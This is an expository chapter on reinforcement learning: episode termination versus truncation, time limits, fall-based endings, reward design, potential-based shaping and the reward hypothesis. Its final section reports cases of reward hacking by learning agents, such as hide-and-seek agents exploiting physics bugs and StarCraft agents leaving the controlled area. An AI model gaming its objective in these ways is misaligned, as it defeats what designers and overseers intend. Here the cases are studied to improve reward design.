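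In an MDP, a termination is a move into an absorbing state, which has no exit and gives no reward. The value of that state satisfies V = 0 + γV, so it is 0 whenever γ is below 1. When γ = 1, any number satisfies the equation, so the modeler has to set V to 0, the sum of the rewards. A truncation stops the recording of a process that would have continued, and it leaves the MDP unchanged.

### Two learning targets

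Many algorithms learn a value function by moving the estimate V(s) toward a target computed from a single step. The target usually includes the current estimate of the next state's value, which is called bootstrapping. The kind of ending determines whether that estimate belongs in the target.

| What happened after the step | Target for V(s) |
| --- | --- |
| The episode goes on | r + γV(s′) |
| Termination | r |
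| Truncation | r + γV(s′) |

In CartPole-v1, with a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, balancing forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the pole is upright at step 500, the correct target is therefore 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. A program that treats the 500-step limit as a terminal state uses a target of 1, the same target as for a pole that has just fallen, and this error spreads to the values of earlier states.

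| Steps left before the limit | Value if the limit is terminal | Value of endless balancing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 100 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 100 |
| 500 | 99.3 | 100 |

The agent observes only the cart and pole, so it can't tell how many steps are left. Suppose it balances so steadily that all 500 states look alike. The target for the last step is then 1 and the other 499 targets are 1 + 0.99V, where V is the value estimate. The estimate settles where V = 1 + 0.99 × (499/500) × V, at about 83.5.

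An error that was the same in every state would not change which action looks best, but in practice the error varies between states. If the cart drifts slowly to the right, it is always on the right when time runs out, and the agent learns to avoid a harmless stretch of track. The cart is then somewhere else when later episodes reach the time limit.

Treating a true termination as a truncation also does damage. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* suggests that leaving a permitted area can count as truncation if the boundary is a physical restriction and not part of the task. In CartPole-v1, however, the end of the track has to be a termination. If it were a truncation, the target would be 1 + 0.99V(s′), but the agent never acts from s′, so no experience would correct V(s′). A neural network would extrapolate V(s′) from states just inside the limit, where a state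 with an upright pole can be worth nearly 100, and the agent would have little reason to stay on the track.

### Tasks with a real deadline

Control theorists have long known that the best action before a deadline depends on the time left, but reinforcement learning benchmarks largely ignored this. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) worked out the consequences in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, both for tasks with a real deadline and for tasks whose time limit only serves training.

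If the deadline is part of the task, reaching it is a termination and the target r is correct. The terminal test then depends on the clock, so the state has to include the remaining time, just as a chess state needs the count for the fifty-move rule. Without it, the agent faces a POMDP in which states that differ only in the time left look the same.

Pardo and colleagues' Last Moment problem shows how much knowing the time can matter. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. B is a trap that gives a reward of −1 at every further step, and the episode ends after T steps. An agent that knows the time stays for T − 1 steps, then jumps and earns 1. Pardo and colleagues say that an agent that doesn't know the time does best by never jumping if T is above 1. That is right from T = 3 upward, but at T = 2, an agent that jumps with probability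 ½ at each step earns ¼ on average, still well short of 1.

In another of their problems, a driver stuck in a queue of cars must reach an exit before time runs out. Waiting moves the car forward one slot with probability 0.5. Overtaking does so with probability 0.8 but causes a crash with probability 0.1. Suppose that the car is one slot from the exit and stays where it is in the remaining cases. With one step left, the driver should overtake. With two steps left, waiting and then overtaking if necessary succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90, while overtaking at once, and again if the car has not moved, succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, so the driver should wait first. The best action in the same slot therefore depends on the time left. Their agent learned a time-dependent policy when it had the remaining time as an input. Without that input, it settled on a fixed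 mixture of the two actions that varied with the random seed.

Pardo and colleagues then ran PPO, a widely used policy-learning algorithm, on 19 simulated control tasks, with and without the remaining time as an input. All but one of the tasks had a limit of 1,000 steps, and each agent had ten training runs. On several tasks the time input raised the score and made training more stable. With γ = 0.99, the standard agent, which lacked this input, often matched the other agent at first and then leveled off. As an agent improves, it reaches the limit more often and so receives more contradictory targets for similar states. With γ = 1 the contradictions are larger, and the standard agent's training often collapsed. In Hopper, the agent with the time input learned to throw itself forward just before the limit to gain a little distance.

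### Tasks whose limit only serves training

A hopper that dives at the end of each episode is useless if the designer wants a robot that keeps hopping. Removing the time limit would solve this, but short episodes are useful because each restart puts the agent in a new situation. Pardo and colleagues propose keeping the limit and using r + γV(s′) as the target when it ends an episode.

They compare the treatments on a single task, the Two-Goal Gridworld. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching one corner of the grid and 20 for reaching the opposite corner. Each move gives a reward of −1, and standing still gives 0. Episodes start in a random cell and last at most three steps.

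| Agent | What it learns |
| --- | --- |
| Limit treated as terminal, time unknown | always head for the nearest goal, even if it is out of reach |
| Limit treated as terminal, time known | head for the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stand still |
| Value estimate continued at the limit | always head for the goal worth 50 |

The agent that stands still when time is short behaves correctly for a real three-step deadline, and the agent that heads for the 50 behaves correctly if there is no deadline. The standard agent solves neither problem. It gives a cell next to the larger goal a value of 49. In cells further away, a third of its steps are the last in their episode, and the target includes the next cell's value only for the other two thirds, so each cell gets −1 + ⅔ × 0.99 times the value of its best neighbor. That gives 31.3 at two moves from the goal, 19.7 at three and 12.0 at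 four. No episode is long enough to cover four moves, so the agent can never earn the 12.0, which is also far below the true value without a deadline, about 44.6.

Pardo and colleagues used the corrected target to train a hopper on episodes of only 200 steps, or 1.6 s, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, more than two hours of simulated time. They also trained Hopper and Walker2d agents on 300-step episodes and tested them for up to a million steps, and the corrected version of PPO clearly beat the standard one. In a third task, a ball pushes a cube to one target after another. Agents trained on 50-step episodes, about long enough to reach one target, were tested on how many they could reach in 1,000 steps, and the correction again made a large difference.

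Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, repeated the test with a different algorithm and a different physics engine, averaging ten runs per task. The correction helped most on Ant and HalfCheetah, where agents reach the time limit more often than in the other tasks. HalfCheetah has no fall condition, so all its episodes end at the limit.

Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons why many agents still perform reasonably without either remedy. The limit may be so long that agents rarely reach it, the observations may indirectly indicate the time (through the distance covered, for example), or the discount factor may be small enough to hide the contradiction. Since the correction's target relies on V(s′), that estimate has to be reliable in the states where episodes stop, so the starting states should vary enough for the agent to explore the later parts of the task.

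### How code marks the difference

Until version 0.26, Gym's step function returned a single flag, `done`, for both kinds of ending, and recorded the reason in a separate dictionary that many programmers overlooked. In July 2022, the Farama Foundation checked the top four search results for "DQN tutorial", DQN being a standard value-learning algorithm. Only one of them handled time limits correctly. Gymnasium's two flags, `terminated` and `truncated`, replaced it, and the correction is a matter of one word:

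```python
wrong = reward + gamma * (not done) * value(next_obs)
right = reward + gamma * (not terminated) * value(next_obs)
```

The library's developers considered keeping `done` and storing the reason for the ending inside it. They rejected the idea because old programs would have kept running without an error but stayed wrong. A real deadline counts as termination under their definitions, and the library has a wrapper that adds the current time step to the observation for tasks that have one.

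The flags alone don't guarantee a correct target, because the program also needs the true last observation. Training programs usually run many copies of an environment at once and restart each copy as soon as its episode ends. Towers (2025) explains in *Deep Dive* that one of Gymnasium's restart modes returns the first observation of the new episode and stores the last observation of the old one under the name `final_obs`. A program that doesn't account for this computes r + γV(s₀), where s₀ is the new starting state. The mistake would be hard to notice in CartPole-v1, because every episode starts with the pole almost upright and V(s₀) is close to the right value anyway, but not in a task where the agent travels far from its start.

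Programs also cut their recordings into stretches of fixed length, often 128 steps, and a stretch usually ends in the middle of an episode. Zehnder (2026) therefore handles three cases in *rl-triton*, a library for computing these targets on graphics processors. A termination contributes no future value. A truncation contributes a value that the user's program must supply, since the next entry in the recording belongs to another episode. At the end of a stretch, the episode continues, and the program must count the value of the next state exactly once. Mistakes here produce plausible numbers and no crash, so Zehnder checks every routine against a separate, slower implementation.

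### Ending an episode at a fall

The 12° limit in CartPole-v1 is as much a human decision as the 500-step limit. A pole at 13° has not yet fallen over, and the equations of motion still apply to it. Reaching the limit is a termination because the designer decided that nothing after it counts. Designers of walking robots also choose termination conditions to shape what an agent learns.

Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, trained simulated characters to imitate recorded human movements. Episodes lasted up to 20 s but ended early if a body part such as the torso or head touched the ground, and the character then got no reward for the remaining time. To measure the effect of this rule, they trained some characters with it and some without, then tested all of them without it, scoring them on a scale where 1 is the highest possible return.

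| Movement | Trained with early endings | Trained without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.355 |
| Spinkick | 0.848 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.974 |

Ending episodes early more than doubled the scores for the acrobatic movements but made almost no difference to walking. Most of the figures come from a single training run, but the gaps are large and Peng and colleagues saw consistent behavior in other runs.

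They give two explanations for why it helps to end an episode when the character falls. A character that falls loses all the reward that would have followed, so it can't settle for lying on the ground and imitating the movement there, as some did without the rule. Ending early also changes the training data. An untrained character falls almost at once, so without the rule most of each 20 s episode would show it struggling on the floor, and the network would use much of its capacity on states that a skilled character never enters.

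The practice is now standard. *RoboStriker* (2026), on humanoid boxing, uses it with thresholds on the height and tilt of the robot's body. The benchmark in *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025) truncates a four-legged robot's episode after a fixed number of steps and counts it as failed if anything but a foot touches the ground.

Ending an episode at a fall discourages falling only if the future it removes has positive value. Suppose a robot loses 0.1 per step in penalties for jerky motion. With γ = 0.99, staying up is worth −10 and falling is worth 0, so the agent learns to fall as soon as possible. In *AGILE*, a workflow for training humanoid robots, Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual fix, a one-time penalty for falling, works only if the penalty is worse than the value of continuing from every state where an episode can end. They instead use r + γV(s′) at every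 ending, as though it were a truncation, then subtract 5 for a fall, add 5 for reaching a goal, and leave a time limit unchanged. Falling is then worse than continuing, whatever the sign of the other rewards.

Terminating at a fall also means that the agent never learns what to do after one. *ReBound* (2026) makes the same point about a car learning to drive fast. If a collision ends the episode, the learned value counts rewards only up to the first collision, so it contains no information about backing away and driving on. Peng and colleagues wanted to keep data from after a fall out of training, but a robot needs that data to learn to get up.

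Two recent methods for humanoid robots relax the rule.

- Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stubborn*, end the episode at random. While the robot's height is off by more than 0.25 m or its orientation by more than 90°, each step ends the episode with probability 0.005. At 50 steps per second, a fallen robot has 200 steps on average, or 4 s, to get up.
- *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) uses a counter. During recovery, the episode ends only after 150 consecutive bad steps, or 3 s.

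With a counter, how close a fallen robot is to the end of its episode depends on how long it has been down, so the state must include the count to have the Markov property. The random rule needs no count because the chance of ending is the same at every bad step, however many came before. Yang and colleagues report that random endings improved robustness in their tests and that no separate reward for getting up was necessary.

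If an episode ends with probability p at a given step, the average target is r + γ(1 − p)V(s′), so a random ending has the same effect as a smaller discount factor. Shapley's stochastic games, which stop with some probability at every step, rely on the same equivalence. With γ = 0.99, the rule in *Stubborn* shortens a fallen robot's horizon from 100 steps to about 67. A designer can also apply the smaller discount without stopping the simulator. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for violations of safety limits, multiplying γ by a factor that shrinks as the violation grows. It handles true terminations and time limits separately.

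How strictly a designer enforces an ending also matters. *CaT* (2024) uses random endings to make a legged robot respect limits on its movement, and the robot learned to cross an obstacle course. The robot learned nothing under a method that cut off the reward at any violation, probably because an untrained robot always violates some limit.

### When the terminal test is learned

All of these endings come from hand-written rules. Some recent systems replace the physics engine with a neural network trained on recordings of a robot, so they must learn the terminal test from the recordings too. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined one such system, the Robotic World Model for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. One network predicts the robot's next state, and another predicts which feet touch the ground and whether the robot has fallen.

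The released recording contains 10,000 steps (200 s) of simulated walking, and the robot never falls in it. The recording consists of ten episodes, but the column that should mark their ends is zero throughout. As a result, 352 of the 9,961 training windows join the end of one episode to the start of another, which did no measurable harm. The lack of falls was more serious, because the network that predicts them had no examples to learn from.

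Singh rebuilt the system, trained simulators on this recording and then trained walking policies inside them. At most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 test episodes in a MuJoCo model of the robot. The MuJoCo model wasn't unreasonably hard, since the walking policy released by the system's developers fell in only 1 of 80 episodes there. When the robot was about to fall, the learned simulators, given the true history of its motion, predicted a fall within the next 0.2 s in only 0 to 12% of cases.

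The policies from these simulators earned higher returns in training (3.79 to 5.13) than a policy that Singh trained in the developers' released simulator (2.07), but that policy fell in only 10% of the MuJoCo episodes. A simulator without falls never penalizes a policy for unstable movement, so the return a policy earns there is a poor guide to how well it walks.

The absence of falls can't be the whole explanation, however. The released simulator also failed to predict all 8 falls of its own policy, and that policy still walked most of the time. The rebuilt simulators were also trained on far less data and lacked the released version's penalty for entering unfamiliar states, and their policies strayed 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as the developers' policy did.

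In a later attempt, Singh trained a simulator on 6 million steps from the MuJoCo model and included the penalty, which grows when several copies of the predictor disagree. Over 2,000 updates, the average simulated episode shrank from 228 steps to 1. The penalty outweighed any reward the policy could get by walking, so the policy learned to trigger the terminal test at once, like the clumsy robot for which falling is worth more than staying up.

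## Utilities and rewards: from the value of an ending to a number at every step

In a board game, the UTILITY function scores only the final outcome, when the terminal test ends play. The agent in an MDP instead collects a reward at every step. To formulate a game as an MDP, a designer must turn the value of the ending into rewards. For a physical task, the designer usually has to invent them.

### Paying the utility at the end

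The simplest way to convert utilities into rewards, already used for Nim, is to set γ = 1 and give a reward equal to the utility on the step that ends the game and 0 on every other step. The return of a finished game then equals its utility, so the expected return equals the expected utility.

This argument assumes that every episode ends. An episode that runs forever has a return of 0, and how good that is depends on the scale. Playing chess forever is as bad as losing if a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, but as good as a draw if they count 1, 0 and −1. Adding a constant to every utility never changes the best policy in a game that must end, but it can when play may continue forever. Chess avoids the problem because its limit on moves without progress ends every game, but many control tasks have no such rule.

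Learning algorithms usually work with γ below 1, and this changes the agent's preferences. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. One line of play wins on the 10th move with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses, and another wins for certain on the 100th move. With γ = 0.99 their values are

- 0.6 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.55 for the quick gamble,
- 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37 for the slow, certain win.

The discounted agent takes the gamble and loses four games in ten that it could have won. It would choose the certain win only if γ were above about 0.994.

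Discounting is sometimes correct. A random ending has the same effect as a smaller γ, so 0.99 is the right factor for a game that has a 1% chance of being abandoned, with a score of 0, after each move. In that game the quick gamble really is better. With γ = 1, a win on move 10 is worth the same as a win on move 100, so an agent in a winning position has no reason to finish quickly.

A designer could cancel the discount by multiplying the utility of a game of T moves by γ^−(T−1), but the state would then have to include the move count. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 2.7 after 100 moves and about 23,000 after 1,000, and few learning algorithms cope well with rewards that vary so much in size.

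### Carrying the return in the state

The conversion also works in the other direction. Any MDP whose episodes end can become a problem with a single payment at the end, if the state keeps a running total. Let g be the discounted reward so far and w the weight of the next reward, starting at g = 0 and w = 1. After a step with reward r,

g′ = g + w·r and w′ = γ·w

The new state is (s, g, w). Its utility is g if s is terminal and zero otherwise. When an episode ends, g equals its return in the original MDP, so every policy has the same value in both formulations.

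In CartPole-v1 with γ = 1, g is the number of steps the pole has stayed up, so a utility that depends on g can distinguish a long episode from a short one, but a utility of the cart and pole alone can't. Adding g to the state makes the state space larger, since two otherwise identical states now differ if the pole has stayed up for 30 steps in one and 31 in the other.

With the running total, an agent can also pursue goals about the total itself, such as keeping it within a given range. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point to recent work on such goals under the name stock-augmented decision-making.

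### Why physical tasks need rewards along the way

An agent rewarded only at the end of a task learns nothing until it reaches a good ending by chance. Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices in a row, each from four options. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in 10¹² attempts, which takes 35 years at 1,000 attempts per second. Until then every episode returns 0, so the agent can't tell which policies are better. This is less of a problem for a program that learns a board game by playing itself, because whenever one side loses the other wins, so even random games contain both outcomes.

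The computer game NetHack has the same difficulty as most physical tasks. A player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and bring it back to the surface. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected behavior by learning systems, explains that agents succeed too rarely to learn from a reward for this alone. Researchers therefore usually train agents on the game's score, which also counts monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

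Rewards that a designer adds to speed up learning are called shaping rewards. Their usual defect, which NetHack shows, is that the agent can collect more from them than from achieving the goal. Course slides from Brown University (2024) give a similar example of a soccer robot that is rewarded for reaching the ball and can earn more by doing that repeatedly than by scoring. A bonus that the agent can earn only once doesn't accumulate this way, but it can still change which episodes rank highest, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes.

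### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

One form of shaping can't change the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, let the designer choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add to each reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential might be high near the goal and low far from it, so that progress earns a bonus and retreat costs about as much. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses are

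(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁))

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and so on down the line. Only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets Φ to 0 at terminal states, the total is −Φ(s₀) for every finished episode. If the episode never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to 0, provided γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Either way, shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of state s under every policy, so the policies keep their order. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the conditions on terminal states and bounded potentials come from later work, not from the 1999 theorem.

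Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any shaping reward of a different form changes the best policy for some choice of transition probabilities and rewards. A designer who knows more about the task may still be able to use such a reward without changing the best policy.

CartPole-v1 gives a small example of the theorem. Its older reward is −1 on failure and 0 otherwise. Multiplying this by 99 doesn't change the best policy. If γ is 0.99 and Φ is −100 in every nonterminal state and 0 in terminal states, an ordinary step gains 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1, and the failing step gains 0 + 100, which turns its −99 into 1. Every step then has a reward of 1, as in the current design. Ignoring the time limit, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

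The same calculation explains why the clumsy robot learns to fall when each step has a penalty of 0.1. With Φ = 10, the reward for an ordinary step changes by 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, and the reward for the ending changes by −10. The step penalty is therefore harmless if falling also has a penalty of 10. The designer left out that second penalty, which made falling attractive.

The ideal potential is V∗, although a designer who knew V∗ would not need learning. With this potential, the shaped action value is Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s), which is the advantage that Baird's method learns, before it is divided by the time step. It is 0 for the best actions and negative for all others, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead.

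### A progress bonus that breaks the task

Suppose the designer keeps the bonus for progress and drops the charge for retreat:

F(s, s′) = max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s))

An agent can now step forward, collect the bonus, step back without penalty and repeat. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested this on two small grid worlds. The agent starts in one corner and gets a reward of at most 1 for reaching the opposite corner. In one world, a line of lava with a single gap blocks the way, and touching the lava ends the episode with no reward.

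Khabibullaev and Dandekar set Φ to minus the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by the starting distance, and γ to 0.99. Stepping forward and back takes six actions, because the agent has to turn around, and earns at most 0.118 each time. Repeating this forever is worth about 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶) ≈ 2.0. An agent two cells from the goal and facing it gets only about 1.2 by walking to it, even counting the bonuses on the way. None of the 20 agents they trained with this bonus learned either task.

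They also tried the proper potential-based form with two potentials. Each row of the table averages ten runs in the lava world, where the agent saw only a 7 × 7 area around it.

| Training reward | Success after training | Episodes ending in lava, first 500,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal only | 76% | 22.5% |
| Potential from straight-line distance | 61% | 53.3% |
| Potential from shortest walkable path | 93% | 28.9% |
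| Progress bonus without a charge for retreat | 0% | 7.7% |

When agents trained on the goal reward alone failed, they mostly ran out of time without crossing the lava line. The shortest-path potential leads agents through the gap, while the straight-line potential points into the lava. The statistical evidence was borderline in this test, but a repeat with a smaller view gave a clearer result.

It also made early deaths more than twice as common, although the theorem held. A step into any terminal state earns a bonus of 0 − Φ(s). Halfway to the goal, that bonus is 0.5, while the best ordinary step earns about 0.12. The bonuses add up to the same total whether an episode ends in lava or at the goal, so they never make lava the best choice. But an agent that hasn't found the goal yet can learn only from the bonuses, and stepping into lava earns the largest one.

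In the world without lava, 3 of 10 agents with the smaller view and the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned, while every agent with the plain reward learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar could not find the cause. The theorem guarantees that adding the potential does not change which policy is best, but not that a particular algorithm will find it.

### Can a reward express every goal?

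Potential-based shaping preserves a goal that a reward already expresses. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is the broader claim that every goal can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time. A designer who can't find a suitable reward should keep looking if the hypothesis is true, but may need a different formalism if it is false.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested the claim for rewards that depend only on the current state, action and next state. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies and asked whether some reward makes exactly those policies optimal. For some tasks, no such reward exists. One example is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, where any direction is acceptable. If "always north", "always east" and the other two such policies are all optimal, then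 every direction is optimal in every square. A policy that keeps changing direction is then optimal too, although the task doesn't accept it.

A smaller task has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. Suppose the process alternates between the states whatever the agent does, and let V(a, b) be the value of choosing a in one state and b in the other. The total is a sum of one part for each state, so

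V(1, 2) + V(2, 1) = V(1, 1) + V(2, 2)

Both acceptable policies can't be better than both unacceptable ones, because the left side would then be larger.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives another example, the mixed strategy in rock-paper-scissors. If playing each move with probability ⅓ is optimal in an MDP, then each move must also be optimal, so always playing rock is just as good. Mixing is necessary only when an opponent can respond to the player's strategy.

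Abel and colleagues also found such tasks by drawing sets of acceptable policies at random for small environments. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets were inexpressible. They gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They also showed that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, which matters for domain randomization.

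Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences about what happens instead of preferences about policies. An outcome in their account is a probability distribution over histories, and a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. They list what the designer's preferences must satisfy:

- Completeness: of any two outcomes, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
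- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: the preference between A and B stays the same if a coin toss replaces either of them with the same third outcome C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: if the designer prefers A to B by some amount, adding the same step t at the start of both multiplies that amount by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

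John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that the first four axioms hold exactly when some utility function u ranks outcomes by their expected utility. With these four axioms alone, the designer can set each step's reward to the change in u that the step causes. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but each one may depend on everything that happened before. Bowling and colleagues proved that a reward depending only on the latest step exists exactly when all five axioms hold, and they have formalized the theorem in the proof language Lean. The factor γ(t) can differ from step to step, and a factor of 0 serves as a terminal test, because nothing after that step counts.

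This explains the counterexamples of 2021, which remain valid. The task of choosing different actions breaks the fifth axiom because action 2 is better than action 1 after action 1 and worse after action 2. Adding a first step can therefore reverse the preference, and multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot do that. If the state records the first action, as a chess state records castling rights, a reward can express the task.

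The axioms are open to objection. Suppose a delivery robot must make as many deliveries as possible while its expected number of collisions per day stays at or below 0.1. Plan A makes 5 deliveries with no collisions, plan B makes 10 with 0.2 collisions, and plan C leaves the robot parked. The designer prefers A because B breaks the limit. If a coin toss replaces the chosen plan with C half the time, B averages 5 deliveries and 0.1 collisions, which is within the limit, and A averages only 2.5 deliveries. The designer now prefers B, which violates the independence axiom. Someone who accepts the axioms would reply that the limit was never a coherent goal and that the designer should instead assign a penalty to each collision. But designers, regulators and customers set limits of this kind.

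A reward that depends only on the present state can fail when the designer cares about risk. Suppose a coin toss pays 0 or 1, after which the agent chooses a further payment of 0 or 1, and the designer values the average total minus three times its variance. Always taking 1 scores 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of what the coin paid gives a total of 1 every time and scores 1. The best choice therefore depends on the earlier reward, which the present state does not record. If the state includes the running total g, a utility that is highest at g = 1 makes the same behavior optimal.

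*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects to completeness. A designer may have no view on how much safety is worth how much kindness, which is different from being indifferent between them, and a single number can't represent the lack of a view. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) illustrates the opposite case, where the goal is one known deterministic policy. A reward of 1 for each action that follows the policy and −1 for any other expresses this goal perfectly, but the designer must already know the solution to write that reward.

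The hypothesis therefore holds for goals that satisfy the five axioms, and it can cover many others if the designer adds information to the state. It does not cover goals that involve hard limits on averages or incomparable values. The theorem also does not specify which rewards a designer should give a robot.

### When agents exploit the simulator

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) defines reward hacking as a change of policy that raises the return under the training reward but lowers it under the reward the designer intended. For example, if the reward for stacking blocks depends on the height of a block's bottom face, a robot may learn to turn the block upside down. Under this definition the fault lies in the reward, but Dharna and colleagues also collected cases in which the reward was as intended and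 another component was at fault.

The best-known example is a hide-and-seek game that Baker and colleagues built in MuJoCo and published in 2020. Two teams of agents moved among blocks, ramps and walls. The hiders had a head start and earned reward for staying hidden, and the seekers earned reward for finding them.

In early versions the floor had no edge, so the hiders always won by picking up a wall, holding it between themselves and the seekers, and running backward forever. The reward was correct, because nobody found them, and so was the physics. In chess, ACTIONS keeps every piece on the 64 squares, but a robot can apply the same forces everywhere, so the transition function or the terminal test has to enforce the boundary. The designers added walls, which changed the transition function, and a penalty for leaving the area, which changed the reward.

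Later the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. A person can't do this, because feet that push the body forward push the box backward just as hard. In the simulation, an agent's action applied a force to its own body whether or not the agent was touching the ground, and the box moved with it. The fault was in the part of the transition function that Baker and colleagues wrote, which turns an action into a force. MuJoCo computed the effects of that force correctly.

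The hiders got rid of the ramps by pushing them into a corner at an angle that forced them through the wall, which was possible because of an error in the engine's contact calculation. The agents had learned to cause this error, unlike the contact errors that spoil benchmark scores, which happen by accident.

Two failures in StarCraft II, a battle game in which each agent controls one unit, look alike on a training curve but have different causes. In one, agents rewarded for damaging enemies left them alive until their shields regenerated, then damaged them again. As with the progress bonus, the agents gained reward each time shields fell but lost none when shields recovered. Shaping the reward with a potential equal to minus the enemies' total health and shields would have subtracted reward for the recovery.

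Without shaping, the agents walked out of the area where the learning program controlled them, and the game's built-in program took over and fought well. This reward was harder to fault. In some states the agent no longer had the move, so the error was in PLAYER, a component that single-agent tasks normally drop. The designers changed the boundary so that the built-in program could not step in.

The terminal test can also encode part of the goal. Simulated humanoids usually learn to walk in episodes that end when the torso drops too low. Batra and colleagues removed this rule while searching for as many different gaits as possible. They sorted the gaits by how long each foot touched the ground and had assumed that near-zero contact was impossible. But without the rule, nothing in the task required the humanoid to use its feet. It fell over at once and slid along on its hips, with its torso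 and hands in the air.

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk on rough ground with a faulty reward, and the fault did not show in the training statistics. He had removed the penalty for twisting the waist because the settings he copied came from a robot that turns at the hips.

| | Waist not in the reward | Corrected policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps with the waist at its 45° limit | 100% | not reported |
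| Average reward | 27.4 | 25.7 |
| Falls | 2.8% | 5.3% |

The reward had no term for the waist, so any small advantage of twisting pushed the joint in one direction until it reached its mechanical limit. The correction changed the reward, so the reward totals may not be comparable, but the twisted robot also fell less often. A designer who watched only reward and falls would have kept the twist. Bora's final version gives the robot a target waist angle, which is zero half the time, and rewards it for matching the target.

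The same robot crept forward when told to stand still. Its reward for following a commanded speed was exp(−v²/0.25), where v is the error in m/s. An error of 0.2 m/s still gives 85% of the maximum, and near v = 0 the curve is almost flat, with a loss of about 4v². If creeping makes balance easier and so adds 0.8v to the reward, the best speed is the one that maximizes 0.8v − 4v², which is 0.1 m/s. An additional penalty of 1.5v outweighs the gain at every speed, and with a penalty of that weight Bora measured a drift of only 0.01 to 0.04 m/s. The evidence comes from one simulated robot, but the calculation applies to any reward that is flat at its peak.

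Opryshko and colleagues propose an automatic safeguard. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, their program forecasts how the policy would develop with and without learning from it, scores both forecasts by the agent's current estimate of return, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. On three MuJoCo tasks with false sources of reward, such as a simulated sensor that fails when HalfCheetah runs fast with its front low, the method did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. It needs initial data in which the exploit doesn't occur, and it learns its estimate of return from the designer's own reward, so it would not have helped with a waist that the reward left out.
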